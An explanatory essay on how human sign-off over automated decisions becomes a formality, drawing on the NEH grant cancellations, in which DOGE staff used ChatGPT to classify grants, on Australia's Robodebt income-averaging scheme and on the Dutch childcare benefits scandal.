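# How Human Authority over Automated Decisions Becomes a Formality

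## What it means to hold a decision in form only

Governments, hospitals and employers use software to score, classify and calculate, and many laws and internal procedures require a person to make the final decision. People often treat this requirement as protection against the system's errors. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the practice, argues that few of them examine what the person actually does. Someone can have the legal authority to decide and can sign every decision, even though the result depends on what a system and its operators produced beforehand.

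This happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship. Congress gave the agency's chairperson the power to award grants, after advice from a council made up mostly of private citizens. In April 2025, letters bearing the name of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, cancelled the funding of more than 1,400 grantees, whose awards came to over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge who heard the grantees' lawsuits traced how the letters came about.

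Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body inside the president's executive office, built the list. NEH employees had already rated each grant's connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration wanted to stop funding. One of the DOGE staff members, Justin Fox, took grants that the employees had marked "not applicable" and put their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked whether each related "at all" to DEI and required an answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the applications. One proposal was to digitise a medical history library's flap books, which have paper flaps that readers lift. ChatGPT's output linked it to DEI for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox copied such answers into the spreadsheets behind the final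 list.

McDonald saw the spreadsheets but did not know that ChatGPT had generated the reasons in them. In an email on 1 April he objected that some of the reasons showed no DEI component and so gave no ground for cancelling, but conceded, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". The DOGE staff rejected his recommendation, drafted the letters, typed his signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald later testified that he "was the final decider", although he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf" and ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants.

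Fox chose the question and adopted ChatGPT's answers, and he and his colleague overruled McDonald, so it would be wrong to say that ChatGPT cancelled the grants. Its output mattered because the people who controlled the list in practice treated that output as sufficient, and the one official whom Congress had empowered could not make them do otherwise.

### Formal and effective authority

An automated output is the score, flag, classification, calculation or recommendation that a system gives a person or puts into effect. The reviewer is the person who must approve, change or reject that output, whatever their job title. Formal authority is decision-making power that a law, delegation or procedure gives a person. Effective authority is the ability to make the result differ from the automated output when there is good reason. McDonald had formal but not effective authority over the grants.

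Economists drew much the same distinction long before the recent wave of AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated "the right to decide" from "the effective control over decisions" and modelled how one person can hold the right while another has the control. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. The superior learns enough to judge the projects with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, since choosing blindly could turn out worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e. If the superior is informed in one case out of ten and the subordinate in nine out of ten, the subordinate controls 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the decisions, although the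 superior has the right to make all of them. Overload and urgency both lower E, so control can move to the subordinate without anyone changing a rule. Aghion and Tirole observe that external members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis before getting involved usually have to accept it.

The model also shows how much a superior loses by accepting a subordinate's choice. If she gains B from her own best choice, she gains αB on average from the subordinate's, where α, at most 1, measures how closely their interests match. Software has no interests, so for automated decisions α can instead measure how well the output serves the purpose for which the reviewer holds the power. A reviewer who accepts everything loses very little if α is near 1, but a reviewer who never examines the output cannot know what α is.

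Aghion and Tirole assume that a superior can always reverse her subordinate once she knows better. That assumption does not hold for McDonald, who formed a contrary view and still could not act on it. Effective authority needs both knowledge and a power of refusal that other people respect in practice.

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the automated output. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them in a way that could have changed the result. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Citing earlier research, Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that this bias can set in even where a person keeps formal authority. Automation bias is one cause of rubber-stamping. Overwork is another, since an overworked official may approve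 a whole queue without trusting the system at all.

### Why laws reserve some decisions for people

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that people should keep the final say, or at least a right of review, where a decision affects someone's liberty or opportunities in life, for example in credit, healthcare, employment or criminal justice. Part of the case is accuracy, because a person can notice a relevant circumstance that nobody thought to record. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, describe a medical system that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done better in the past because doctors had given them much better care. A hospital that acted on the classification alone might have withdrawn that care.

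Other reasons have little to do with accuracy. Proportionality requires a consequence to fit the fault. Someone who misread a form and someone who forged one may owe the same sum without deserving the same treatment. Mercy goes further, since the official withholds a consequence that the rules allow, perhaps because the person is ill or recently bereaved. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) makes a similar point when it links the quality of oversight to a person's ability to recognise when reflection or restraint is needed.

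Someone must also be able to answer for the result, which means giving reasons, hearing objections and taking the blame. *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers in the NEH case argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument, holding that a classification becomes the government's own once officials adopt it as part of an official act.

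These goods are hard to write into a target because a target must be measurable. In Ji's account, need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score and risk becomes a probability. Each substitute may match the original closely in ordinary cases, but a system that optimises the substitute cannot detect cases where the two differ. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely on quantifiable data and exclude qualitative data, which changes the nature of the decision.

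Rules have a different weakness, in that someone must think of the exceptions in advance. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a vehicle-licensing office where a clerk must turn a driver away for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. When Connecticut later changed its rule to accept digital cards, they remark, the system became more forgiving but no more human, since the clerk still could not exercise judgment in the next unusual case. Mercy is the hardest to capture in rules. A rule that waives a penalty after a bereavement creates a conditional entitlement, which does not cover the next unforeseen hardship. Proportionality requires an official to weigh things that have no common unit. No measure of accuracy can capture answerability, because two identical refusals can differ in whether anybody is able to explain them.

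A human decision-maker is not always preferable. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept full automation for tasks that are rote, uncontroversial and low in stakes, and even for some grave ones, such as lotteries, which are meant to keep anyone from judging who deserves what. Human discretion allows whim and prejudice as well as mercy. Fox, for example, kept a list headed "Craziest Grants" and admitted that the label reflected his and his colleague's "subjective" views.

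### Four arrangements that look alike

An organisation that says people remain responsible for its automated decisions may be describing any of the last three of these arrangements, and sometimes, less honestly, the first:

- No person takes part. A camera system issues a speeding fine that no official has looked at.
- A person remains but may not depart from the output. The licensing clerk delivers the refusal and has no power to change it.
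- A person may depart from the output but lacks the time, information or incentive to do so. Officers in recent conflicts approved the outputs of targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, in cases that *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts.
- A person could depart from the output but defers to it. Flight crews followed an automated recommendation that they would not have made themselves, according to 1999 research that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

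Confusing the clerk's case with the flight crew's leads to the wrong remedy. The clerk may already think the refusal absurd, so training in scepticism would not help. A new legal right to override would not help the flight crew either, because they already had that power. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against mistaking human presence for human judgment. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) goes further, arguing that a person can be a necessary step in every decision and provide no oversight, while a supervisor who watches the system from outside and steps in only when something looks wrong may provide a good deal.

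A clerk with no power over a decision can leave the public worse off than open automation would. People who face a clerk suppose that a good argument or a sincere plea might change the outcome, so they put their effort into persuading the clerk. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this arrangement "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features kept only as ornament, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter.

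Real workplaces mix these arrangements. In Spatola's account, time pressure, productivity targets and repeated exposure to helpful outputs gradually make acceptance the sensible habit, so officials who at first defer because they lack time may later defer even when they have it. McDonald's position was also mixed. The statute put him in charge, but DOGE's staff did not let him depart from their list, and because he did not know where the reasons came from, he could not see how little weight they deserved.

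### Six questions, in order

Someone who has to judge whether a person still decides can work through the following:

1. At what point does the result become fixed? A score, a list or a default setting may have settled the matter long before anyone signs. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both require an answer to this before any other.
2. May the person change the result, under the rules as colleagues and superiors actually apply them?
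3. Can the person change it, given the time, the information and the competence available?
4. Does it pay the person to change it, or does disagreement bring extra work, missed targets or trouble with superiors?
5. Does the person in fact change results?
6. Do those changes help? A reviewer who overturns correct outputs makes matters worse.

Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because an early "no" usually makes the later answers meaningless. Counting overrides among clerks who have no power to override would measure only their obedience. At the NEH, an investigator could have stopped at the second question. Asking the fourth would also have turned up a message of 31 March in which Fox wrote to McDonald of "pressure from the top" and said that DOGE would "prefer that you remain on our side". Fox's colleague later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and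 that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

The middle questions on the list match fairly well with an account that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier work. On that account, a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access (an adequate understanding of the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Because these are all properties of the overseer, someone could have all four and still be placed at the wrong point in the process, or intervene often without improving anything, so the first and last questions need to be asked separately.

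The answer to the fifth question is easy to misread, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be doing the job properly if the outputs are correct. If a system were always right, a diligent reviewer and an idle one would leave identical records, and only their response to a wrong output would distinguish them. Before 2025, NEH chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time because, an official testified, they trusted the peer review behind them. Experts had evaluated those proposals, and the chairs could still refuse and sometimes did. By contrast, the two DOGE staff members who drew up the cancellation list had not read the applications, and McDonald's objections to the list had no effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and that auditors check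 a sample of the agreements. A form that requires reasons only for overrides doesn't record the reasons for approvals, which is where any rubber-stamping would occur.

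## Tracing the decision in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Computers compared the earnings people had declared to the benefits agency with those employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the government asked the person for an explanation and could claim a debt if it received none it accepted. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

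The common description of Robodebt as officials rubber-stamping a computer's errors fits some stages of the scheme, from the tax-office match to the tribunal, much better than others.

The Department of Human Services designed and operated the scheme. It also ran Centrelink, through which Australians claim benefits. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, later investigated both departments as head of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of how the scheme worked and why it lasted.

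### How the officer's part shrank

For some years before Robodebt, Human Services had matched tax and benefit records and used the mismatches to pick out about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest gaps and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient to see whether the gap had a simple explanation and, if it did not, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The mismatch was a reason to investigate, and a debt could follow only after the officer had established the facts.

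Under Robodebt, the tax-office figure became enough to support a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Human Services ran several versions of the scheme, which its successor, Services Australia, lists by name. In the government's reply to the Royal Commission, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counted the reviews under three of these versions.

| Version | Period | Reviews | The officer's part |
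|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | Before 2015 | About 20,000 a year | Investigated the mismatch and established whether a debt existed |
| Manual intervention | 2015 | Outside the government's count | Handled the case by hand, but relied on the tax figure if nobody replied |
| Online Compliance Intervention | 2016 to early 2017 | 220,439 | Intended to be none in most cases |
| Employment Income Confirmation | From early 2017 | 681,292 | More staff to deal with enquiries, while averaging continued |
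| Check and Update Past Income | October 2018 to November 2019 | 247,459 | As in the version before |

The manual stage matters because the department had already changed what counted as proof while people were still working on the files in 2015. Automation then removed most of these people from the process, but they had already stopped establishing the facts.

### From a mismatch to a demand

A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, since someone may have earned the money in months when they claimed nothing. The plan nevertheless covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, 2010–11 to 2012–13. At the old pace, officers would have needed more than 43 years to review them. Human Services assumed that so many mismatches must include a lot of debt. Holmes points out that the department's officers had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most promising files from each year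 and had probably found most of the money.

The department then sent each person a letter telling them to go online and explain the gap. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year. The employees who set up the system left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to use the website, and managers told compliance officers to direct recipients there too. The department sent letters for former claimants to whatever postal address or online account it still had for them, although some had moved or no longer checked the account. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact, so the department could have foreseen that most people would not reply.

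Replying was hard even for those who got the letter. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the questions covered earnings from up to five years earlier. Some employers had gone out of business. Some recipients had left a job on bad terms, or did not want to tell a former employer that they had claimed benefits. Recipients also lacked the legal powers that an officer could have used to obtain the records.

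A prompt reply could also do harm. The letter asked people to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned, and some confirmed them because the total for the year was right. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread this total over the whole period and might raise a debt from the result.

### The arithmetic of income averaging

Income averaging divides a person's annual income by 26 and treats the result as what they earned in each fortnight. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had little or no income. The two methods give the same result for someone on a steady wage, but different results for casual, seasonal and part-year workers, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year.

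An invented benefit rule shows the size of the error. Suppose that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Her job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives the full benefit. She reports all of this correctly and owes nothing. The tax office holds one figure for her, $26,000 for the year, and averaging treats it as follows:

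- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight on benefit: 0.50 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450
- False debt: $450 × 13 = $5,850

Robodebt could also add a penalty of 10 percent, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

Her false debt comes entirely from missing dates. If the employer had told the tax office that the job lasted 13 fortnights, dividing by 13 would have put $2,000 in each fortnight of work and nothing in the rest, and there would have been no debt. The real system often used the employment period the employer gave, but employers did not have to state it more precisely than the financial year. A single request for payslips would have been enough to correct the error.

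Even with correct dates, averaging could overstate a person's debt. Under the same invented rule, a man who receives benefits throughout and earns $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose one $500 payment. Averaging treats him as earning $1,000 in each fortnight and cuts each payment by $450, so he appears to owe $400 more than he does.

Compliance officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that it matched their actual earnings. Under Robodebt it became the normal method, though officials later defended it as a last resort for people who supplied no information. By the department's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system by 27 January 2017. Employers could still have provided better evidence, but the department had stopped asking them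 for it.

Once averaging produced an overpayment, the system raised the debt and sent a notice that did not explain the calculation. The 10 percent penalty was especially hard to justify, because the law allowed it only where a person had failed to report a change in income. That finding of fault requires evidence about what the person did. Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered the grounds for the penalty.

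The department then pursued the debts without inquiring further into the facts. It deducted money from people still on benefit and required former claimants to agree to repayments. A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) to members of the later class action also refers to demands from debt collectors and the seizure of tax refunds. Some people first heard of their debt when a collector contacted them.

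### Fixing the result in the budget

Senior officials and ministers settled the result unusually early, in the first three months of 2015, before the scheme had sent any letters.

Human Services had raised the idea in late 2014, and Social Services' in-house lawyers had advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 Human Services officers put the plan to Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, in a brief that recorded Social Services' view that the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March a new version was ready for Cabinet. Its drafters left out averaging and the legal risks, stated that no legislation was needed and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the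 same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

Money explains much of the haste. The budget package was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure, and Holmes found that the savings depended on doing nearly all of the work without officers. An honest proposal would also have required Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. Holmes thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition.

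Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, helped write the proposal. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), he intentionally misled Social Services officers during its preparation. The ministers on the Cabinet committee had the formal authority to accept or refuse the scheme, but they could not weigh a method that the paper they were given did not mention. Morrison's position was somewhat different because he had signed a brief that mentioned the need for legislation.

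### What happened when people objected

Some staff saw the problem immediately. Riotact (2023) published extracts from anonymous submissions to the Royal Commission. In one, a former Centrelink employee said colleagues had considered averaging illegal and unfair "from day one". Others described a culture of fear and intimidation. Anonymous accounts from people who chose to come forward cannot show how common such views were, but named witnesses gave similar evidence. The Canberra Times reports that Ms Taylor, a front-line worker, was one of several public servants who told the Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. In January 2017, when ministers and officials were publicly insisting that the system had not changed, she received an email to staff from Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services.

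Being senior did not make it much easier to change the system. The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports evidence from Karen Harfield, the department's general manager for customer compliance, that she knew by about September 2016 that the system was averaging the income of more people than intended. She said senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required a higher number of interventions. Any officer who wanted to investigate more files would have faced the same problem, since each hour spent on an employer's pay records reduced the savings the government had already counted.

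Outside reviewers worked under similar pressure. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that the Digital Transformation Agency, which advised on government online services, had four days instead of four weeks to review progress in January 2017. The agency asked others not to present its involvement as an endorsement of the proposed changes.

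By then, newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts and the suicide of a young man, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister explaining why averaging gave false results. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, Human Services paused it, adjusted it and resumed it. About four in five of the reviews the government counted came after the end of 2016.

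The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services supplied a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought averaging was permissible "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court decision. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials also handed over the 2014 opinion and said the scheme had since changed to let recipients correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had let them do so from the beginning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

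### Why tribunal rulings did not stop averaging

A person who disputed a debt could ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set government decisions aside. Doing so took confidence and some understanding of what had happened, and the department's paperwork made that understanding almost impossible to gain. On internal review, payslips could reduce a debt to nothing, but a complaint about averaging itself was unlikely to succeed because the department maintained that averaging was lawful.

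By contrast, several members of the tribunal had effective authority over the debts in front of them and used it. They set debts aside on the ground that an average cannot by itself show what anyone earned.

Human Services carried out the tribunal's orders in each individual case, usually by gathering other evidence, but went on averaging income for everybody else. If it believed the rulings were wrong, it should have referred them to Social Services, which could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level for a more authoritative answer. The law also required the head of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so claimants and their lawyers could not easily discover that others had already won on the same point. Anyone auditing the scheme's appeals would have found genuine overrides by independent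 people, but these had no effect on the hundreds of thousands of debts that never reached a tribunal.

Human Services did refer one tribunal decision to Social Services. In that case, decided in mid-2018, a tribunal member relied on an article by Professor Carney, a former member, and held averaging unlawful. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm advised in a draft delivered in August 2018 that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

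Two people then sued in the Federal Court. After the first, Masterton, filed her case in 2019, government lawyers warned Human Services that averaging had no basis in the statute. The department chose to recalculate her debt from other evidence and reduce it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. It also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September 2019 that an average could not establish a debt without evidence of steady fortnightly income. The government settled the second case, Amato, and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019, it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data.

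### Where rubber-stamping fits

The Department of Human Services designed its 2016 online system to run from sending the letter to raising the debt without an officer in most cases. The system was therefore more like an automatic speeding fine than a careless reviewer approving a computer's output. It would be wrong to blame those debts on inattentive staff, because no officer had to approve them.

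The officers of the 2015 manual stage are harder to classify. If their instructions obliged them to use the tax figure whenever nobody replied, they were like the licensing clerk who has to turn a driver away. If they were free to ask an employer for records and did not, rubber-stamping describes their work fairly well. The later versions of the scheme raise the same difficulty. Human Services brought in many temporary and agency workers after 2016 because the online system had failed, and Holmes describes their task as coping with enquiries. Such a worker could help someone enter a payslip, but answering enquiries is a different job from finding out what a recipient who had not replied had earned.

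The Ombudsman's 2017 report comes closer to the ordinary sense of the phrase, because he had the power to investigate and doubted the legal explanation but did not challenge it. However, he was approving a whole scheme, and officials had deceived him about it.

Fixing the system's software faults would not have prevented the false debt of $5,850 either, because dividing the year's income by 26 was the intended calculation. Because of those faults, the system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when two versions of an employer's name failed to match.

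Having an official sign off on each demand would probably have added little. An official approving thousands of demands a week, with only a tax figure and the recipient's silence, would have had nothing to check the result against. Officers before 2015 could reach a different conclusion because they had the file, a conversation with the recipient and the employer's records. But their method left most mismatches unexamined, and some of the people involved had certainly been overpaid. Holmes accepts that some recipients owed money, although she questions how many of the debts were large enough to justify pursuing people years later.

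### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations. On automated decisions, it asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which:

- people affected by a decision have a clear path to review
- departments state on their websites that they use automation and explain in plain language how it works
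- departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

A further recommendation is to consider giving some body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and ease of use.

None of these would require a person to approve each automated decision, but other recommendations on the list call for human judgment. Staff should consider a person's circumstances before recovering a debt, and should generally pause recovery while the debt is in dispute. Managers should consult front-line staff when designing a programme and respond to what they report. The agencies should bring legally significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and the tribunal's successor should publish the important ones.

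Published rules would have exposed Robodebt's use of averaging while its sponsors were leaving it out of a Cabinet paper, and published rulings would have made it much harder for the government to lose cases one at a time without the public noticing. But much still depends on officials who are willing to act on bad news, and Holmes herself wrote that lasting change would depend on the will of the government of the day. In its formal response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 of the recommendations that it counted. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that, on automation, the government committed only to considering a legal framework and an auditing body.

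### Settlements and findings against officials

The scheme's victims brought a class action, and in May 2020 the Solicitor-General told the government that it had no prospect of defeating part of their claim. The government then announced that it would refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It settled the class action that November, and Murphy approved the terms in June 2021. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and he remarked that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

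The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, including what Holmes called "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The claimants' lawyers challenged the settlement in 2024. A Federal Court judge approved a further $548.5 million in June 2026, with about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million for administration and $13.5 million in legal costs. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the $1.7 billion that the original package was supposed to save.

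Most claimants have had to wait for the money. The lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government promised compensation would not reduce anyone's benefits. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the settlement legislation received royal assent on 18 September. A dispute over the funder's share was still open in August, when *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company that had financed the case had appealed.

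Individual officials have faced findings but few penalties. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Wong's *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music* reported that the public service commission named two former heads of Human Services, Campbell and her successor Renee Leon. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but none by the other four people Holmes had referred to it, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not send either case to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court and the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

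## Tracing the decision in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials worked on cases from the first check to the final appeal, whereas most Robodebt demands went out without an officer's approval. Even so, for years the national tax authority treated parents who had made small mistakes, or none at all, as fraudsters and reclaimed whole years of childcare allowance from them. The debts could run to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

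Parents have been able to claim the childcare allowance since 2005. It covers part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96 percent for those with the lowest incomes. Parents must pay the rest and be able to prove that they did. The tax authority pays in advance, based on the parent's own estimate, and calculates the final amount later, so parents tend to learn of a mistake after the money has gone to the childcare provider. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives committee of inquiry, computer systems were so poor in the early years that a check could come as much as five years after the award.

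A parent could come under suspicion because a computer had given the application a high score or because officials distrusted the childcare provider. The same repayment rule applied in both cases.

### A high score without a reason

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran a "risk classification model" each month before it paid out childcare and housing benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how it worked. Developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct with others classed as incorrect, and used several dozen indicators to tell them apart. Each new or changed application earned points on these indicators, and the total was its risk score, which ranked it by its estimated chance of error or fraud. The model could also adjust itself as new examples came in. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically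 and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

The official who opened the file received no explanation of the score, and so could not discount it when citizenship had raised it. The official had only a general warning that something was probably wrong, with no specific point to check, so the safest response was to ask the parent for everything.

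Officials, rather than the score, decided whether the parent was entitled to the allowance. They checked the application against the legal conditions and could request documents or telephone the parent. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of how officials handled these files, counts nearly 93,000 selected applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare allowance. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest, so they were not simply converting high scores into refusals.

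A correction rate of 60 to 70 percent also does not prove that the model was good at finding errors. Officials applied rules under which a missing signature could be a reason to pay nothing, and the study did not assess whether their decisions were right.

Selection also affected parents before anyone had looked at their files. Amnesty International says that it immediately led to the suspension of payments. According to the government study, new applicants had to wait for their money, while parents who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until the check was complete. Even by this milder account, the automated output alone was enough to delay a new applicant's allowance.

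The study's sample gives some idea of how thorough the checks were. Among 600 childcare files that the model had selected, officials wrote to 448 parents for information. Of these parents, 221 replied incompletely or not at all, and officials sent a reminder to only 71 of them. When officials sent no reminder, they went straight to reducing or stopping the allowance. As in Robodebt, failing to reply counted against the recipient.

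The researchers compared these files with others that officials had checked because the allowance was large. In that group, only 14 of 197 parents who had failed to reply in full got a reminder. The researchers found no sign that parents selected by the model were treated more harshly. This is evidence against the idea that the score itself made reviewers severe, though experiments on Dutch civil servants can test that more directly. But the comparison group also carried a high-risk label, so the finding may only mean that the department treated everyone it suspected about equally badly. The department's own caseworkers recorded the data, although two outside professors checked the design and results.

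### Stopping the allowance for a whole group

The other route began with the childcare provider. In spring 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits, and politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. That summer the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud by others.

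When this team suspected a childcare business, the benefits department could stop the allowance of every parent who used it. The department called this a "soft stop" because it took effect on a future date. Each parent had until then to prove their entitlement with a large set of documents. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, the senior official in charge of the team, told colleagues that about 80 percent of the clients in such a group were "bad" and 20 percent "good". He later testified that the figures were assumptions and that he had meant them as a warning. His superior accepted the approach anyway. Managers also lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit that February, from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

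Even if the assumption had been correct, stopping the allowance for 300 families would have cut off 60 who had done nothing wrong. In the best-known case, CAF 11, it was badly mistaken. On 10 April 2014, managers decided to stop the allowance of about 302 parents who used a childminding agency called Dadim. The form ordering the stop gave few reasons or none. Inspectors did not examine the records at the agency's office until late May. The tax authority, its fraud investigators and the prosecution service then concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the department went on treating the parents as potential fraudsters. The Dutch National Ombudsman condemned its conduct in 2017, but top officials did not accept until June 2019 that the suspicion itself had been wrong.

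People, not an algorithm, chose the Dadim parents, based on tips from a municipal health service. A caseworker who later opened one of these files could examine the documents, but this formal check came after the decision that mattered most to the family, which was to stop the allowance. In its weekly reports, the team also treated it as improbable that a parent had acted in good faith.

Officials also profiled people by nationality without using the model. According to Amnesty International, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

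### A small shortfall and a full repayment

Once an official had found a fault, the "all or nothing" rule determined the amount. A parent who could not prove she had paid all her childcare costs lost her entitlement for the entire year. Other faults, such as a missing signature on the contract with the childminder, could have the same effect.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the allowance covers 90 percent, or €9,000. The mother owes the remaining €1,000 but has proof of paying only €700.

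- Under all or nothing, she is entitled to nothing and must repay €9,000.
- Under a proportionate rule, she is entitled to 90 percent of the €9,700 she can account for, which is €8,730, and must repay €270.

Actual shortfalls could be even smaller. In one case that reached the highest administrative court, a parent had paid all but €115.44 of the €11,891 owed, and the tax authority had set the year's allowance at zero because of that shortfall. Families with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances and so faced the largest repayment demands.

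As with income averaging in Robodebt, the calculation caused the damage while working as intended, but the statute did not clearly require it. In 2009 the benefits department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could pay nothing to parents who had not paid their own share of childcare costs. He replied that the department could set a lower allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits. He considered the strict reading only "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters.

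From then on, caseworkers were in the same position as the licensing clerk. Even if they could see that a parent had paid all but a few hundred euros, they had no power to take that into account.

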